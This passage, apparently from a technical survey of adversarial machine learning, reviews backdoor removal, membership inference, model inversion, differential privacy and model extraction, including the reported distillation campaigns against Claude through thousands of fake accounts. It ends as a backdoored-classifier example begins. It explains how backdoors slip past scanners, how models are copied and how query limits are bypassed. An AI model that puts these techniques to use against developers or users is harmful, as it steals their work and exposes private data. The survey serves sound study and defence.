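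Adversarial training may make it easier to remove a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger. In Weng and colleagues' ImageNet test with a complicated watermark, Neural Cleanse reduced backdoor success from 96.3 to 39.8 per cent on an ordinary network and from 49.7 to 4.0 per cent on an adversarially trained one. But the ordinary network was trained on mislabelled poison and the other on correctly labelled poison, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference. Reconstruction works less well when the trigger varies from image to image. It flagged none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in a model infected by AdvTrojan, whose trigger works only in combination with a perturbation.

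Pruning removes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, often ones that are inactive on clean images. It can keep the model accurate, but the backdoor often survives. In Gao and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, one pruning method left average backdoor success at 79.00 per cent, with a clean accuracy of 92.17 per cent. Neural attention distillation, which retrains the model under the guidance of a partly cleaned copy, left backdoor success at 7.77 per cent and clean accuracy at 88.20 per cent. Their combined adversarial training gave more protection but lost more accuracy. Unlike the combined training, pruning and distillation both need some clean data.

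Data inspection uses the filters described in the previous section, which look for training images with unusual internal features. These filters can fail on an adversarially trained network. When 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 data was poisoned, all the images that one filter removed from an ordinary network's training set were poisoned, but under 10 per cent of those it removed from an adversarially trained network's training set were. This comparison, also by Weng and colleagues, again varied the labelling as well as the training. Theory still offers a reason to improve such filters. Manoj and Blum prove that, under their assumptions, finding enough of the poisoned examples and learning a model that resists the backdoor are nearly equivalent problems, so a method for solving one can be converted into a method for solving the other.

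Adversarial examples can also help repair a model that already has a backdoor. Niu and colleagues attacked infected CIFAR-10 classifiers with small perturbations meant to cause an error without targeting any particular class. In one case, more than 40 per cent of the altered images ended up in the backdoor's target class, whereas a clean model spread them almost evenly over the classes. The three-feature classifier shows why. Its weights are (2, −1, −3), so the most damaging small $\ell_2$ change lies mostly along the third feature, in the direction of the trigger. Niu and colleagues therefore fine-tune the infected model on its own adversarial examples with correct labels, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, this method does not train on the full poisoned dataset. It uses a small extra set of images and includes steps to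 filter out any poison in it.

Some models have weaknesses that act like backdoors even though nobody planted them. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 models from public sources that were trained normally on clean data. They found 315 such weaknesses, with at least one in every model. Existing backdoor scanners found at most 65. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9 per cent of the picture caused 93.82 per cent of the validation images to be assigned to a single class. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, inserting the word "tomatoes" could reverse the result for 90 per cent of the test reviews. Checking the origin of the training data would not have prevented either problem. The researchers removed the weaknesses they studied by retraining the models against the triggers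 they had found, which reduced accuracy by less than 2 per cent.

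## Membership inference and model inversion

Membership inference and model inversion are two of the main privacy attacks on training data, and adversarial training can make both easier. Privacy attacks extract information from a model, even one whose answers are all right, whereas evasion, poisoning and backdoor attacks aim to make a model give wrong answers.

Suppose a hospital trains a face-recognition model on photographs of its patients, so that a camera at the door can match each arrival to a patient number. In membership inference, an attacker who has a photograph tries to find out whether it was in the training set. If a photograph of the attacker's neighbour was in the set, the attacker learns that the neighbour has been a patient there. In model inversion, the attacker starts without a photograph, picks an output such as patient number 17, and reconstructs a face that the model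 would match to it.

Membership inference can work using only queries to the model, as Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues (2021) explain in *Survey*, a review of how trained models leak data. The strongest inversion attacks on detailed photographs use the model's weights.

### Why stable predictions can reveal training data

Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to the exact values in its input, but privacy depends on how sensitive the model is to the records it learned from. The developer can keep the model's answers stable only around the training inputs, and this stability carries over only partly to new ones, so an unusually stable answer is a sign that the input was in the training set.

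For example, the hospital's model might give the right patient number for two photographs of the same person, with a confidence of 0.99 for one from the training set and 0.96 for a new one. These values are too close to tell the photographs apart reliably. The attacker then alters both photographs with PGD. The model has learned to handle such alterations of the training photograph, so its confidence falls only to 0.95 on that one, but to 0.50 on the new one. A threshold of 0.8 now separates them.

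Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, built membership inference attacks and tested them on models trained with six robust methods. Three were forms of adversarial training, and three were verifiable methods, which minimise a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss. The attacker guessed "member" when the model's confidence in the correct label was above a threshold. They measured that confidence on the original input, on an altered version and, for the verifiable methods, in the proven worst case.

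Half the records in each test came from the training set, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Membership advantage rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 100 per cent:

$$\text{advantage} = 2 \times (\text{accuracy} - 0.5)$$

The attacker's advantage is the share of training records that the attacker flags minus the share of other records it flags by mistake. For example, an accuracy of 75.67 per cent gives an advantage of 51.34 per cent. The table shows the most accurate attack on each model.

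| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on altered training images (%) | Accuracy on altered test images (%) | Membership advantage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | Ordinary | 4.53 | 2.92 | 11.70 |
| Yale Face | PGD | 99.00 | 77.63 | 37.66 |
| Yale Face | Verifiable | 94.42 | 69.68 | 52.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 4.35 | 4.14 | 14.24 |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 96.91 | 68.06 | 28.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 14.86 |
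| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 96.08 | 46.61 | 51.34 |

Song and colleagues report that robust training multiplied the membership inference advantage by up to 4.5 on Yale Face (photographs of 38 people under different lighting), 2 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and 3.5 on CIFAR-10. The figure of 4.5 comes from interval bound propagation, a verifiable method. PGD training multiplied the advantage on Yale Face by 3.2.

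To check that robust models depend more on individual records, the researchers removed 60 CIFAR-10 images from the training set, ten at a time, and retrained the models. Removing an image changed the robust model's confidence in it more than the ordinary model's. PGD training also raised the membership inference advantage outside image classification, from 10.72 to 20.26 per cent on a dataset of smartphone movement readings.

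Some records were much more exposed than others. In a stronger attack on the robust CIFAR-10 model, Song and colleagues altered each image towards every wrong class in turn and trained a separate attack model for each correct class. The attack identified members with 90.57 per cent accuracy among cat images and 68.88 per cent among car images.

These tests favour the attacker in some ways. The threshold attacks used whichever threshold worked best, but a real attacker would have to estimate it, for instance by training similar models. Members also usually make up much less than half of the examples. If only one photograph in a hundred came from the training set, and an attack with 75.67 per cent accuracy made both kinds of error equally often, only about 3 per cent of the photographs it flagged would be members.

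Hiding the confidence scores would not stop every attack. Jegorova and colleagues describe attacks that use only the predicted label and test how stable it is when the input changes. Adversarial training creates this stability around its training data.

### Robustness or overfitting

Membership inference usually works better on models that overfit, meaning they perform better on their training data than on new data. Adversarially trained models often overfit badly when measured by their accuracy under attack, as the section on small input changes described. The question is whether they leak membership information because of this overfitting or because of robustness itself.

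When Song and colleagues raised the training budget on CIFAR-10 from 2/255 to 4/255 and 8/255, the attacker's accuracy rose from 66.54 to 72.43 and 75.67 per cent. It also rose when they altered a larger share of the training images. Both changes also widened the gap between the model's performance on altered training images and on altered test images, so the attacker's gains may not be due to robustness itself.

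Their Fashion-MNIST results separate the two explanations better:

| Training | Clean test accuracy (%) | Accuracy on altered test images (%) | Training–test gap under attack (points) | Membership advantage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.18 | 4.14 | 0.21 | 14.24 |
| PGD | 90.88 | 68.06 | 28.85 | 28.98 |
| PGD with regularization | 86.98 | 78.65 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Interval bound propagation | 86.26 | 78.44 | 4.16 | 5.34 |

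The regularization in the third row pushes the model to produce similar scores for original and altered images. The models in the last two rows were more robust on test images than the plain PGD model and leaked less than even the ordinary one. Robustness therefore does not have to increase this leak, although these two models lost 5 to 6 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training. For the three robust models, the advantage is close to the gap between training and test accuracy under attack. On Yale Face the same regularization helped less, reducing the advantage from 37.66 to 26.28 per cent, still more than twice the ordinary model's. Song and colleagues left open whether the conflict between robustness and privacy is fundamental.

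Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved that adversarial training can either raise or lower the risk. The proof uses the loss gap, which is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on training data:

$$G = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[L] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[L]$$

The larger this gap, the more an attacker can learn from a record's loss. In Hayes's artificial problem, each feature is a random number whose mean is $\mu$ times the label, and the classifier is linear. Ordinary training makes a feature's weight positive or negative depending on whether the feature times the label averages above or below zero over the training set. Adversarial training in effect moves this cut-off from zero to the budget $\varepsilon$, because a perturbation within the budget can cancel any feature with a smaller average.

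If $\mu$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, adversarial training halves the distance between the cut-off and the true average. Chance differences between training sets are then more likely to change the weight, so the model depends more on its particular training examples. Hayes proves that for budgets below $\mu$, adversarial training has a larger loss gap than standard training once the training set passes a certain size. With these values and a standard deviation of 1, two examples are enough.

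With a budget of $2\mu$, adversarial training always has the smaller gap. But an attacker with that budget can turn a typical input of one class into a typical input of the other, so this part of the proof has little bearing on realistic robust models. The CIFAR-10 experiments are more informative. With 200 to 500 training images and a budget of 8/255, robust models resisted membership inference better than ordinary ones. As the training set grew, both leaked less, but the ordinary models improved faster and ended up leaking less than the robust ones.

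These results suggest that adversarial training increases the leak mainly through overfitting. Early stopping and extra training data should therefore help, since both reduce robust overfitting. Synthetic images are a less certain remedy if their generator was trained on the private data, because it may leak that data too.

Removing overfitting does not remove all the risk. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) notes that an attacker who can only query a model could exploit any difference between the distributions of its scores on training and test data. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, point out that even models that generalize well can expose a small subset of their training records. An average over the whole dataset can hide this exposure, and the people in that subset may be the ones it would harm most.

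### Inverting small images

Model inversion works much like an evasion attack. The attacker starts from some image and changes its pixels to raise the model's score for a chosen class. On an ordinary network this usually produces an adversarial example that means nothing to a person.

In *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) compared two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with an adversarially trained one. In their simplest attack, they started from a plain grey image and altered it to raise the network's score for "bird". An ordinary network classified the result as a bird after 3 steps, but the images recovered from it were full of repeated, fractal-like patterns. The adversarially trained network, which had the same architecture, took 1,136 steps and yielded clearer images, each showing a single subject. The attack on the ordinary network stopped early because almost any starting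 image has an adversarial example nearby. Adversarial training removes many of these, so the search must continue until it finds something more like the real class.

The second attack worked at several resolutions, starting with a coarse image and adding detail later. This improved results against the ordinary networks but not against the robust one, which had fewer adversarial examples to interfere with the attack. The third attack trained an image generator to produce realistic pictures that the target network would put in the right class. Against ordinary networks, the generator soon learned to fool the target with slight noise, so its pictures mostly reflected the attacker's own data.

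For each reconstruction, Mejia and colleagues also found the most similar training image and measured the distance to it. The distance averaged 82.4 for the robust network, and 97.1 and 132.5 for the ordinary ones. This evidence is modest because it comes from a single robust network and because each network's own features determined which training image counted as most similar.

The reconstructions also showed the common features of a class more than they copied particular photographs. They reproduced backgrounds that most images of a class shared, such as water behind ships, but not the varied backgrounds of the dog pictures. A generic bird reveals little about anyone, but each class in the hospital's model is one person, so the features its images share include that person's face.

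### Inversion and non-robust features

Many defences against inversion try to make a network depend less on its training images. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, argue that these defences work instead by pushing the network towards non-robust features, which predict well but do not survive small alterations. Because people cannot see these features, a picture built from them does not look like anyone.

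Most of the tests used photographs of celebrities. The attacker had the network's weights and a face generator trained on pictures of other people, and searched for a generated face that the network would match to a chosen name. A separate classifier then labelled each of these reconstructions with a name, and the reconstruction rate is the share it labelled correctly.

Two of their experiments show that inversion does not depend on memorization. In one, they shuffled the names in the training data, so that the network could only memorize them. The network fitted 99.6 per cent of the training labels but was only 0.1 per cent accurate on new photographs, and the inversion attack failed. Membership inference would be easy on such a network, because the network gives the recorded label for almost all training images and almost no new ones.

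In the other experiment, Torp and colleagues deleted 97.8 per cent of the pixels from every image before training. The attack still had a reconstruction rate of 59.2 per cent, compared with 63.4 per cent for a network of similar accuracy trained on complete images, because the face generator could fill in the deleted pixels. Under some theoretical guarantees, those pixels are perfectly private, but the guarantees assume an attacker with no such outside knowledge. More data and less overfitting, which reduce membership inference, may therefore do little against inversion.

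The defended networks were then tested for robustness. The next table covers ResNet-152, a large network, trained on one of the face datasets. Robust accuracy is measured at a perturbation budget of 0.0005 on pixel values from 0 to 1, about a sixtieth of the usual 8/255.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Reconstruction rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 89.9 | 88.2 |
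| BiDO | 92.8 | 84.7 | 78.0 |
| MID | 95.0 | 77.0 | 39.1 |
| TL-DMI | 91.1 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| NegLS | 90.6 | 76.9 | 16.0 |

BiDO and MID penalize dependence between the training images and the network's internal features, and TL-DMI trains only the later layers on the private images. For these three defences, a lower reconstruction rate went with lower robust accuracy. Across 18 networks, each undefended or with a defence of this kind, a regression on clean accuracy and on robust accuracy at three budgets predicted the reconstruction rate with an R-squared of 0.95. The R-squared was the same without clean accuracy, and 0.49 with clean accuracy alone.

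An R-squared of 0.95 is less conclusive than it sounds, because the regression fitted five coefficients to only 18 networks and used a version of the statistic designed for proportions. With a different inversion attack, the value fell to 0.84, and an ordinary linear regression for that attack gave an adjusted R-squared of 0.63. The pattern also has exceptions. On the second face dataset, MID cut the reconstruction rate of a smaller network from 63.4 to 38.6 per cent while raising its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.0025 from 8.4 to 16.8 per cent. At a budget of 8/255, nearly all the networks had a robust accuracy of zero, so the trade-off concerns input changes far smaller than those in the usual tests.

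As Torp and colleagues expected, the relationship did not hold for defences that obstruct the attacker's search, such as NegLS, which makes the network overconfident. In the table, NegLS has a low reconstruction rate and keeps most of its robustness at this tiny budget. On a smaller network, however, its reconstruction rate was 64.9 per cent, and 93.2 per cent under the other attack.

### Reversing adversarial training

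To test for a cause, Torp and colleagues designed a training method that deliberately favours non-robust features:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y')\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary training. In the second, $y'$ is a wrong label chosen at random. If $x$ is a photograph of Ann and $y'$ is "Ben", the developer finds a tiny alteration that pushes the network towards "Ben", then trains the network to answer "Ben" for the altered photograph. Adversarial training would instead teach it to keep answering "Ann". $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, so $\lambda = 0$ leaves only ordinary training.

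They trained ten ResNet-152 networks, using reversed training on a randomly chosen half. The average reconstruction rate was 84 per cent for the ordinary networks and 6.5 per cent for those with reversed training. In the main comparison, reversed training lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points and protected privacy better than all seven existing defences they tested. Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.0005 fell from 89.9 per cent to zero.

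The reversed training almost certainly caused the drop in reconstruction, because the assignment was random and the difference was so large. The reason is less clear. Torp and colleagues think the network no longer encodes enough visible detail to rebuild a face. The detail may also still be there but the search gets stuck among adversarial examples, as it did on Mejia and colleagues' ordinary networks, in which case a better search might recover more. On the second face dataset, the reconstruction rate after reversed training was 4.9 per cent with one attack and 18.8 per cent with another. All the attacks were existing ones, run with their published settings, so an attack designed against this defence would be a stronger test.

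The experiment also tested the opposite of adversarial training. None of the seven existing defences it compared was adversarial training itself, so the results do not show whether adversarial training would raise the reconstruction rate above the 84 to 88 per cent of an ordinary network. The direct evidence for such an increase is still Mejia and colleagues' work on small images, which agrees with the explanation based on features.

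The tests also covered only faces and some pictures of dogs, and the attacker always had the network's weights and a good image generator for the subject. An attacker who can only send queries would probably recover less. Torp and colleagues leave open whether the trade-off extends to language models or image generators.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Suppose two datasets $D$ and $D'$ are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training method $M$ is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

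$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\eta}\,P[M(D')\in S] + \nu$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. The usual symbols are $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, but those already stand for the perturbation budget and the alteration here. A small $\eta$ means that the record hardly changes the probability of any outcome, and $\nu$ is a tiny allowance for failure.

This addresses membership inference directly, because the attacker is trying to tell those two datasets apart. Let $t$ be the chance that the attacker says "member" when the record was in the training set, and $f$ the chance when it was not. With $\nu = 0$, the guarantee requires $t \le e^{\eta} f$. Applied to the answer "not a member", it also requires $1-f \le e^{\eta}(1-t)$. Together these limit the membership advantage:

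$$t - f \le \frac{e^{\eta}-1}{e^{\eta}+1}$$

For $\eta = 0.1$ the limit is 5 per cent, for $\eta = 1$ it is 46 per cent, and for $\eta = 4$ it is 96 per cent, which is almost no protection. The limit applies to every attack, including future ones, and to every record, including unusual ones that an average can hide. With $\eta = 1$, no attack could on average reach the 51 per cent advantage found for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model.

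The guarantee is less useful against inversion because it covers one record at a time, and a face-recognition model may be trained on 50 photographs of the same person. For all 50 together, $\eta$ is 50 times as large. A developer can instead define a "record" as all of one person's data, but then training has to hide much more, and a model meant to recognise that person cannot hide everything about them.

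*DeMem* (2024) describes the standard training method, which caps gradients and adds noise. The same method gave poor results against data poisoning. According to Khalil and colleagues, the protection often comes with a large loss of accuracy.

Combining differential privacy with adversarial training is difficult, as *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) explains. Adversarial training can increase the influence of individual examples, which differential privacy has to limit. Adversarial training may also create several altered copies of each example. Processing these copies takes much more time and memory, and the developer has to count their combined effect on the privacy guarantee because they all contain information about the same person.

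There is also evidence that private training makes models less robust. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* attributes this to the capped gradients and added noise, which slow training and leave the boundaries between classes less smooth. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss under attack for a simple type of network. This limit rises with the amount of privacy noise, but the actual loss need not. Torp and colleagues cite two experimental studies from 2021 that found private training could make models more vulnerable to adversarial examples. They also cite a 2023 paper by Yuan Zhang and Zhiqi Bu showing that a differentially private model can be robust. The privacy guarantee therefore does not rule out robustness, even if the usual training method often reduces it.

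## Model extraction

In model extraction, the attacker sends inputs to a model, records its outputs and uses them to build a copy. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues distinguish thieves, who want to use the model without paying to train or query it, from attackers doing reconnaissance, who want the copy to prepare a different attack such as evasion.

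A thief needs an accurate copy, which does well at the original's task, whereas an attacker doing reconnaissance needs a faithful one, which gives the same answers as the original, including its errors. On the five test inputs in the first section, the two-feature classifier misclassified only (0.5, 0.7). A copy that classified that input correctly but misclassified (0.3, 0.4) would also be 80 per cent accurate, but it would agree with the original on only three of the five inputs. A perfectly faithful copy agrees with the original on every possible input, but its weights may differ, because networks with different weights can compute the same function.

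### Solving for the weights

Adversarial training does not make a linear classifier that returns its score any harder to extract. With two features, the three queries from the first section, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), return $b$, $w_1 + b$ and $w_2 + b$, which is enough to recover the bias $b$ and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ whatever their values. The original two-feature classifier returns 0, 2 and −1, and after one step of adversarial training it would return 0, 2.019 and −0.967.

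Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used the same idea against models that return a probability $p$ instead of a raw score $s$. In logistic regression $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, so the attacker recovers the score with

$$s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An attacker can convert the probabilities from a logistic regression model back into linear scores. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.881 and 0.269 become scores of 0, 2 and −1. Recovering a model with $d$ features this way takes $d+1$ queries. Tramèr and colleagues tried their attacks on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services, targeting models in their own accounts. Copying one Amazon model took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested.

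A neural network's weights cannot be found so simply, but the attacker can search for weights that reproduce the recorded probabilities. For a small network with 2,225 unknown values, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with it on 99.96 per cent of test inputs. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), copies of some small networks gave outputs within 2⁻⁴⁵ of the originals' on all but about one input in a billion.

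Exact copying is not always feasible. Jagielski and colleagues prove that, for images with 256 levels per pixel, exactly copying some networks with only 30 units in a layer would take on the order of 10²⁴ queries. Attackers who want to copy a large network therefore usually train a new one on its outputs, and how the developer trained the original could then matter.

### Whether robust models are easier to copy

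Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, found that adversarially trained image classifiers were easier to copy than ordinary ones. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The attacker did not know the original model's architecture or have its training data. To copy the CIFAR-10 and SVHN models, the attacker sent up to 50,000 unrelated photographs from ImageNet, recorded the probabilities the model returned, and trained a network of a different design to reproduce them. For MNIST, the queries were pictures of clothes.

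The table shows how often the copies agreed with the originals on SVHN test images. The training budgets are measured on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

| Training of the original | Original's clean accuracy (%) | Agreement, 15,000 queries (%) | Agreement, 25,000 queries (%) | Agreement, 50,000 queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.14 | 57.50 | 72.01 | 84.84 |
| FGSM, 0.10 | 96.41 | 63.35 | 78.74 | 86.97 |
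| FGSM, 0.15 | 96.37 | 61.85 | 76.03 | 84.62 |
| PGD, 0.05 | 96.40 | 63.37 | 75.59 | 87.37 |
| PGD, 0.10 | 96.47 | 65.83 | 76.76 | 86.28 |

Across the three datasets, copies of adversarially trained models reached up to 1.2 times the accuracy of copies of ordinary models, and up to 1.2 times the agreement with the model being copied, in some cases with less than three quarters of the queries. The advantage was largest when the attacker had few queries and had nearly disappeared by 50,000 queries. Khaled and colleagues suggest that adversarial training changes the boundaries between classes and the probabilities near them, which the attacker learns from.

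The study is weak evidence about adversarial training as developers usually practise it. Khaled and colleagues made a set of adversarial images in advance, added them to the training data and retrained, whereas standard PGD training computes new ones at every step. Their models' clean accuracy rose slightly, which is unusual for adversarial training. The retrained models also had more training images than the ordinary ones, and more data alone might explain part of the difference. The researchers did not compare them with a model given the same number of extra, harmlessly altered images.

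The closest thing to a replication gave mixed results. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) copied models they had adversarially trained at four budgets. They copied an undefended model only in a separate experiment, so how often copy and original agreed can be compared only roughly.

| Dataset | Undefended (%) | Budget 0.01 (%) | Budget 0.03 (%) | Budget 0.05 (%) | Budget 0.10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
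| Census records | 99.1 | 95.3 | 96.4 | 97.0 | 98.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.9 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 96.2 |
| LFW (faces) | 94.6 | 87.9 | 89.1 | 90.7 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5 | 83.9 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 86.8 |

On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation size of 0.03 (close to the usual 8/255), the adversarially trained model was harder to copy than the undefended one, the opposite of what Khaled and colleagues found. Only the Fashion-MNIST result clearly supports their finding. The 99.7 per cent figure for LFW comes from a model whose clean accuracy had fallen to 66 per cent. That model may have given almost every face the same label, which would make it very easy to copy.

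Waheed and colleagues think adversarial training may make extraction easier because it makes class boundaries more predictable, but call for tests with stronger defences and newer architectures. The evidence so far does not show that adversarial training consistently makes extraction easier or harder. Even the largest difference in these studies is small compared with what an attacker gains by sending more queries.

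### Copying the robustness as well

Khaled and colleagues also report that copies of adversarially trained models were about as robust as the originals. However, in explaining this result, they describe test images built to fool the original. The copies had been trained on quite different images, so changes designed to fool the original may have missed the copies' weaknesses. Attacks computed on each copy would have been a harder test.

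*Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples* (2023) reports that existing extraction methods lost either accuracy or robustness, or suffered from robust overfitting. It proposes querying the original model with images altered until the attacker's copy assigns every class the same probability. These images lie near the boundaries between classes, so the original model's answers show the attacker where it places those boundaries.

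Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, developed this idea for an attacker who has no real images and sees only the predicted label. The attacker uses a generator to make images that the current copy assigns to chosen classes. The attacker then alters these images to make the copy less certain, and trains it on the labels the original model gives them. On CIFAR-10, the original had an accuracy of 82.57 per cent on clean images and 47.91 per cent under AutoAttack, while the copy reached 77.86 and 39.51 per cent.

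The thief therefore gets most of the benefit of the developer's expensive training, but the attack used 38.4 million queries, about 770 for every image in the CIFAR-10 training set. Tramèr and colleagues found a minimum price of 50 cents per thousand queries on Google's service in 2016. At that rate, the attack would cost $19,200. With half as many queries, the copy lost about 2 to 4 points of clean accuracy and 3 to 5 points of robust accuracy.

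### Using a copy to prepare evasion

An attacker with a copy of the model can use it to look for adversarial examples without sending suspicious queries to the original. With the two-feature classifier's weights, for example, an attacker can calculate exactly how far (0.6, 0.5) has to move before its label changes, then send the service only an altered input that works. Tramèr and colleagues note that this matters most for models meant to catch attackers, such as spam and malware filters.

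A neural-network copy is less exact, so some attacks fail to transfer. Yuan and colleagues ran PGD at 8/255 on several stand-ins for a robust CIFAR-10 model, then tried the altered images on the model itself:

| Where the attacker computed the alteration | Success against the original (%) |
|---|---|
| The original itself | 31.25 |
| A robust model trained on the original's data | 24.33 |
| Yuan and colleagues' copy | 24.59 |
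| Copies made by three earlier methods | 9.06–14.52 |

Earlier extraction methods copied a model's accuracy but not its robustness, and attacks built on ordinary models tend to transfer poorly to robust ones. The copy made by Yuan and colleagues was as useful to the attacker as a model trained on the private data.

Adversarial training still limits the damage from model extraction. A perfect copy would be as useful to an attacker as the original's weights, which attackers in tests such as AutoAttack already have. Extraction therefore does not lower a properly measured robust accuracy. It does remove any added protection from keeping the model secret, and it helps the attacker search for input changes outside the perturbation budget used in training.

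### Copying language models through their interfaces

Developers of language models usually call this kind of copying distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that distillation is also a normal and legitimate way for companies to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about competitors who do it without permission. They want a capable model and have little reason to reproduce the original's mistakes, so their goal is what Jagielski and colleagues call accuracy.

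In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that China's DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *25.000 cuentas falsas para clonar Claude* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September Anthropic had named seven Chinese developers. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (ClawBeat, 2026) summarises its claim that one Alibaba campaign had reached 151 million exchanges and targeted Claude's written reasoning. Anthropic's figures are part of accusations against its competitors, and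 they do not measure how much the competitors' models improved.

Adversarial training does almost nothing to prevent this kind of copying, because the copier can send ordinary requests, such as programming tasks, and wants the model to answer them well. The copy also may not inherit the original's resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic warns that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, since the copier can choose to train on only the useful answers.

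### Defences against extraction

Query limits work best against attacks that take many queries. They cannot protect a small linear model, which a few dozen queries may reveal completely. For larger models, attackers can get around the limits by opening more accounts. At 1,000 queries a day, Yuan and colleagues' attack would take one account about 105 years, but 25,000 accounts could finish it in under two days. In the campaign that Anthropic reported in June, each account averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

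Khaled and colleagues describe monitoring systems that check whether a user's successive queries follow an unusual distribution, or whether many of them look unlike the data the model was built for. Such a system should detect someone sending thousands of ImageNet photographs to a model that reads house numbers. It is much less likely to detect an attacker who spreads realistic inputs over many accounts. According to ClawBeat, some of the Chinese developers also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which produces no new queries to monitor.

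Coarser outputs give the attacker less information per query. If the two-feature classifier rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, the three queries return 0.50, 0.88 and 0.27, and the attacker recovers weights of about (1.99, −0.99), which is still a very good copy. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still worked far better than an attack using labels alone.

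Returning only labels helps more. For linear models, it raised the number of queries about fiftyfold, to 2,050 on average, because the attacker had to search for the points where the label changes. That protection has shrunk as attacks have improved. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) describes a label-only attack on neural networks that used 500 times fewer queries than the previous best method and produced better copies. Withholding confidence scores also affects honest users, who may need them.

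The closest equivalent for language models is to hide the model's reasoning and show only the final answer. Anthropic restricted access to Claude's reasoning, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimates that distillers harvest around 90 to 99 per cent less data, but calls the evidence early. The company can count only the copying it detects, and a competitor can still train on the final answers.

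Differential privacy protects the training records, not the weights, so it does not prevent extraction. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training method that sets every weight to zero regardless of the data. This method is perfectly private, but an attacker can still copy the resulting model exactly.

Watermarks help an owner prove that someone has copied a model. In one approach that Khaled and colleagues describe, the service changes its answers to a small share of queries, for example up to 0.5 per cent, and keeps a record of them. An attacker who sends 50,000 queries then trains on up to 250 altered answers. The owner later puts the same queries to the suspected copy. If the copy repeats many of the altered answers, it probably learned them from the original. This works only after the theft and only if the owner can query the copy, so it does not help against someone who keeps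 the copy private and uses it to prepare evasion attacks.

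## Why a robustness score is not a measure of security

A buyer who compares two image classifiers with robust accuracies of 44 and 74 per cent might conclude that the second is more secure. Both figures can be correct and the conclusion still wrong, for these reasons:

1. A robustness score applies only to the threat model of the test.
2. Attackers can choose among several ways of attacking a system.
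3. No single property of a model blocks all of them.
4. A high score against one kind of attack therefore puts no limit on the total risk.

Suppose success is worth $V$ to an attacker, and attack $i$ costs $c_i$ and works with probability $p_i$. A well-informed attacker picks the attack with the largest expected gain:

$$\max_i\,(V p_i - c_i)$$

Suppose a successful attack is worth $V$ = £1,000 to the attacker. Computing a subtle alteration costs £100 and works 56 per cent of the time against the first classifier and 26 per cent against the second, so the expected gain is £460 against the first and £160 against the second. A sticker costs £10 and fools either classifier 60 per cent of the time, for an expected gain of £590. The attacker uses the sticker in both cases, so the second classifier's extra 30 points of robust accuracy do not reduce the attacker's expected gain.

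### A high score with a working backdoor

A backdoor can leave the score completely unchanged. Let $g$ be the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, with a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent. A dishonest supplier adds one rule and sells the result as $f$:

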